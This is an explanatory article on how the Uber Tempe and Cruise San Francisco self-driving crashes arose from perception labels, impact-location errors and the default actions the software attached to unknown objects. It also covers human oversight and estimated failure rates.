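The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, not the software, as the probable cause. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften the impact. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators, and the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

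### What Uber changed

Uber made several changes before it resumed testing in December 2018:

- The software keeps an object's earlier positions when the label changes.
- It can give a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.
- It no longer suppresses braking in an emergency.
- It brakes hard even when that can only soften a collision.
- Volvo's own emergency braking system stays on while Uber's software is driving.

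Uber changed how the software predicts paths and responds to danger, and the NTSB's account of these changes doesn't mention removing the "other" label. This fits the view that the label wasn't the main fault.

Uber then simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The new version identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time to avoid her. Because both the label and the path prediction changed, the simulation can't show whether the car would have stopped if the new software had also labeled her "other".

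Volvo's braking system doesn't depend on Uber's labels, but Uber had switched it off during tests to avoid possible radar interference. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, later recreated the crash with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed down substantially before hitting it.

### The wrong impact location in San Francisco

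On October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped with her underneath. It then drove forward again, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause, and Cruise (2024) released a redacted version of the analysis. After a collision, the taxi's software chose its response in three steps:

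1. It decided whether it had hit a vehicle or something else. It treated everything else, including objects it couldn't classify, as a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian.
2. It estimated whether the impact was at the front, the rear, the left side or the right side, using its tracking of nearby objects just before contact.
3. It estimated the severity from this and other information, and chose how to stop.

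The second step failed because, just before contact, the sensors used for this estimate detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out toward the next lane. The software placed her at the side of the car, although the front bumper had hit her. It therefore rated the collision as less severe and had the car pull over instead of making an emergency stop.

An error in the taxi's map compounded the problem. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but the map mislabeled the edge of that lane. The software therefore determined that the taxi had to keep moving, and it set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping.

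The taxi assigned the collision to the wrong type and acted on that classification. This was a forced match only in a loose sense, because the correct category, "front", was on the list. The error was closer to misidentification, which is usually mild in a monitor but had serious consequences here because each category led to a different action.

The case does resemble a forced match in one respect, because the software had inconsistent evidence about where the woman was and still chose one of four locations. The published text describes no "uncertain" result, although redactions cover much of the surrounding explanation. A designer could add that result and have it trigger an emergency stop. The taxi would then sometimes block traffic after a minor bump, but that is usually less harmful than dragging someone.

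Another option is to refer the decision to a person. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that the taxi should at least have needed approval from Cruise's remote staff before it moved again. The taxi had just tracked a pedestrian being hit by a car a few feet away and then lost track of her. The remote staff connected to its video and audio within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. As in Tempe, a person might have helped, but the system did not wait for that person to decide.

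### What each car did when it didn't know

Both cars failed to keep a correct label on a pedestrian, but their software attached different actions to an unknown object or event.

| Car | What the software didn't know | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | What an object outside the car's path was | Assumed it would stay still and drove on |
| Cruise, before impact | What was occupying the road directly ahead | Braked and steered away |
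| Cruise, after impact | What kind of non-vehicle it had hit | Treated it as a pedestrian |
| Cruise, while dragging the woman | Why one wheel was turning differently from the others | Stopped |

In San Francisco, the self-driving car's software classified the woman as a pedestrian only intermittently after the Nissan hit her. Exponent concluded that this did not contribute to the dragging, because the software would have treated an unclassified object the same way as a pedestrian. A missing label was harmless at that step because the software's default action was cautious.

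The last row had the largest effect. The woman's body resisted the taxi's motion, and the resulting mismatch between its wheels put the software into a fault state that stopped the car, although the software still hadn't recognized that anyone was underneath. According to Koopman, the taxi might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. The fault state worked like a catch-all category, since it triggered a safe response to a problem the software couldn't identify.

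The contrast with Uber has limits. Uber's software also counted an unknown object as an obstacle if it was directly in the car's path, so it might have responded to the occupied space in front of the Cruise taxi. The taxi's own software ordered braking just a quarter of a second before contact, which reduced its speed by only 0.5 mph. Exponent calculated that the taxi would have had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact to avoid the woman, about when she landed in its lane.

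The two crashes show that the risk of a null label depends on the action attached to it. With the same classifier and the same error rate, a car can be programmed to slow down for unknown objects or to ignore them. Slowing down causes more false alarms, because many unknown objects are plastic bags or patches of steam. Instead of ignoring an object or braking hard, a car can also slow a little, leave more room or keep predicting the object's path from its movement. These responses are much less disruptive than hard braking when the object turns out to be harmless.

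### How common such failures are

Two crashes can establish that a mechanism exists, but not how often it causes harm. Investigators study trips that end badly, and neither crash report includes a count of the times the same rules worked well. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and operators said they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. The NTSB gives no figures for how often the software labeled those people "other", or how often the one-second delay prevented needless braking.

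Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay, but by then it was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash. At the lower speed a car needs less than a third of the distance to stop, so the software has more time to settle on a label before it must brake. The result is therefore weak evidence about false alarms at the original speed.

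After the San Francisco crash, Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), using driving records and simulations, that its collision software could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The recall covered 950 copies of the software. If 950 cars each drove 50,000 miles a year, there would be between one such collision every two years and almost five a year.

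Outside investigators couldn't narrow this range much. The US road safety regulator reviewed 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians, of which five involved a collision and three an injury (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2025). Five collisions are too few to estimate how often the software mistakes the point of impact. Cruise's update was meant to keep the car stationary in a crash like the one in San Francisco, but the company has since ceased operations, so there will be no more driving data with which to test the estimate or the update.
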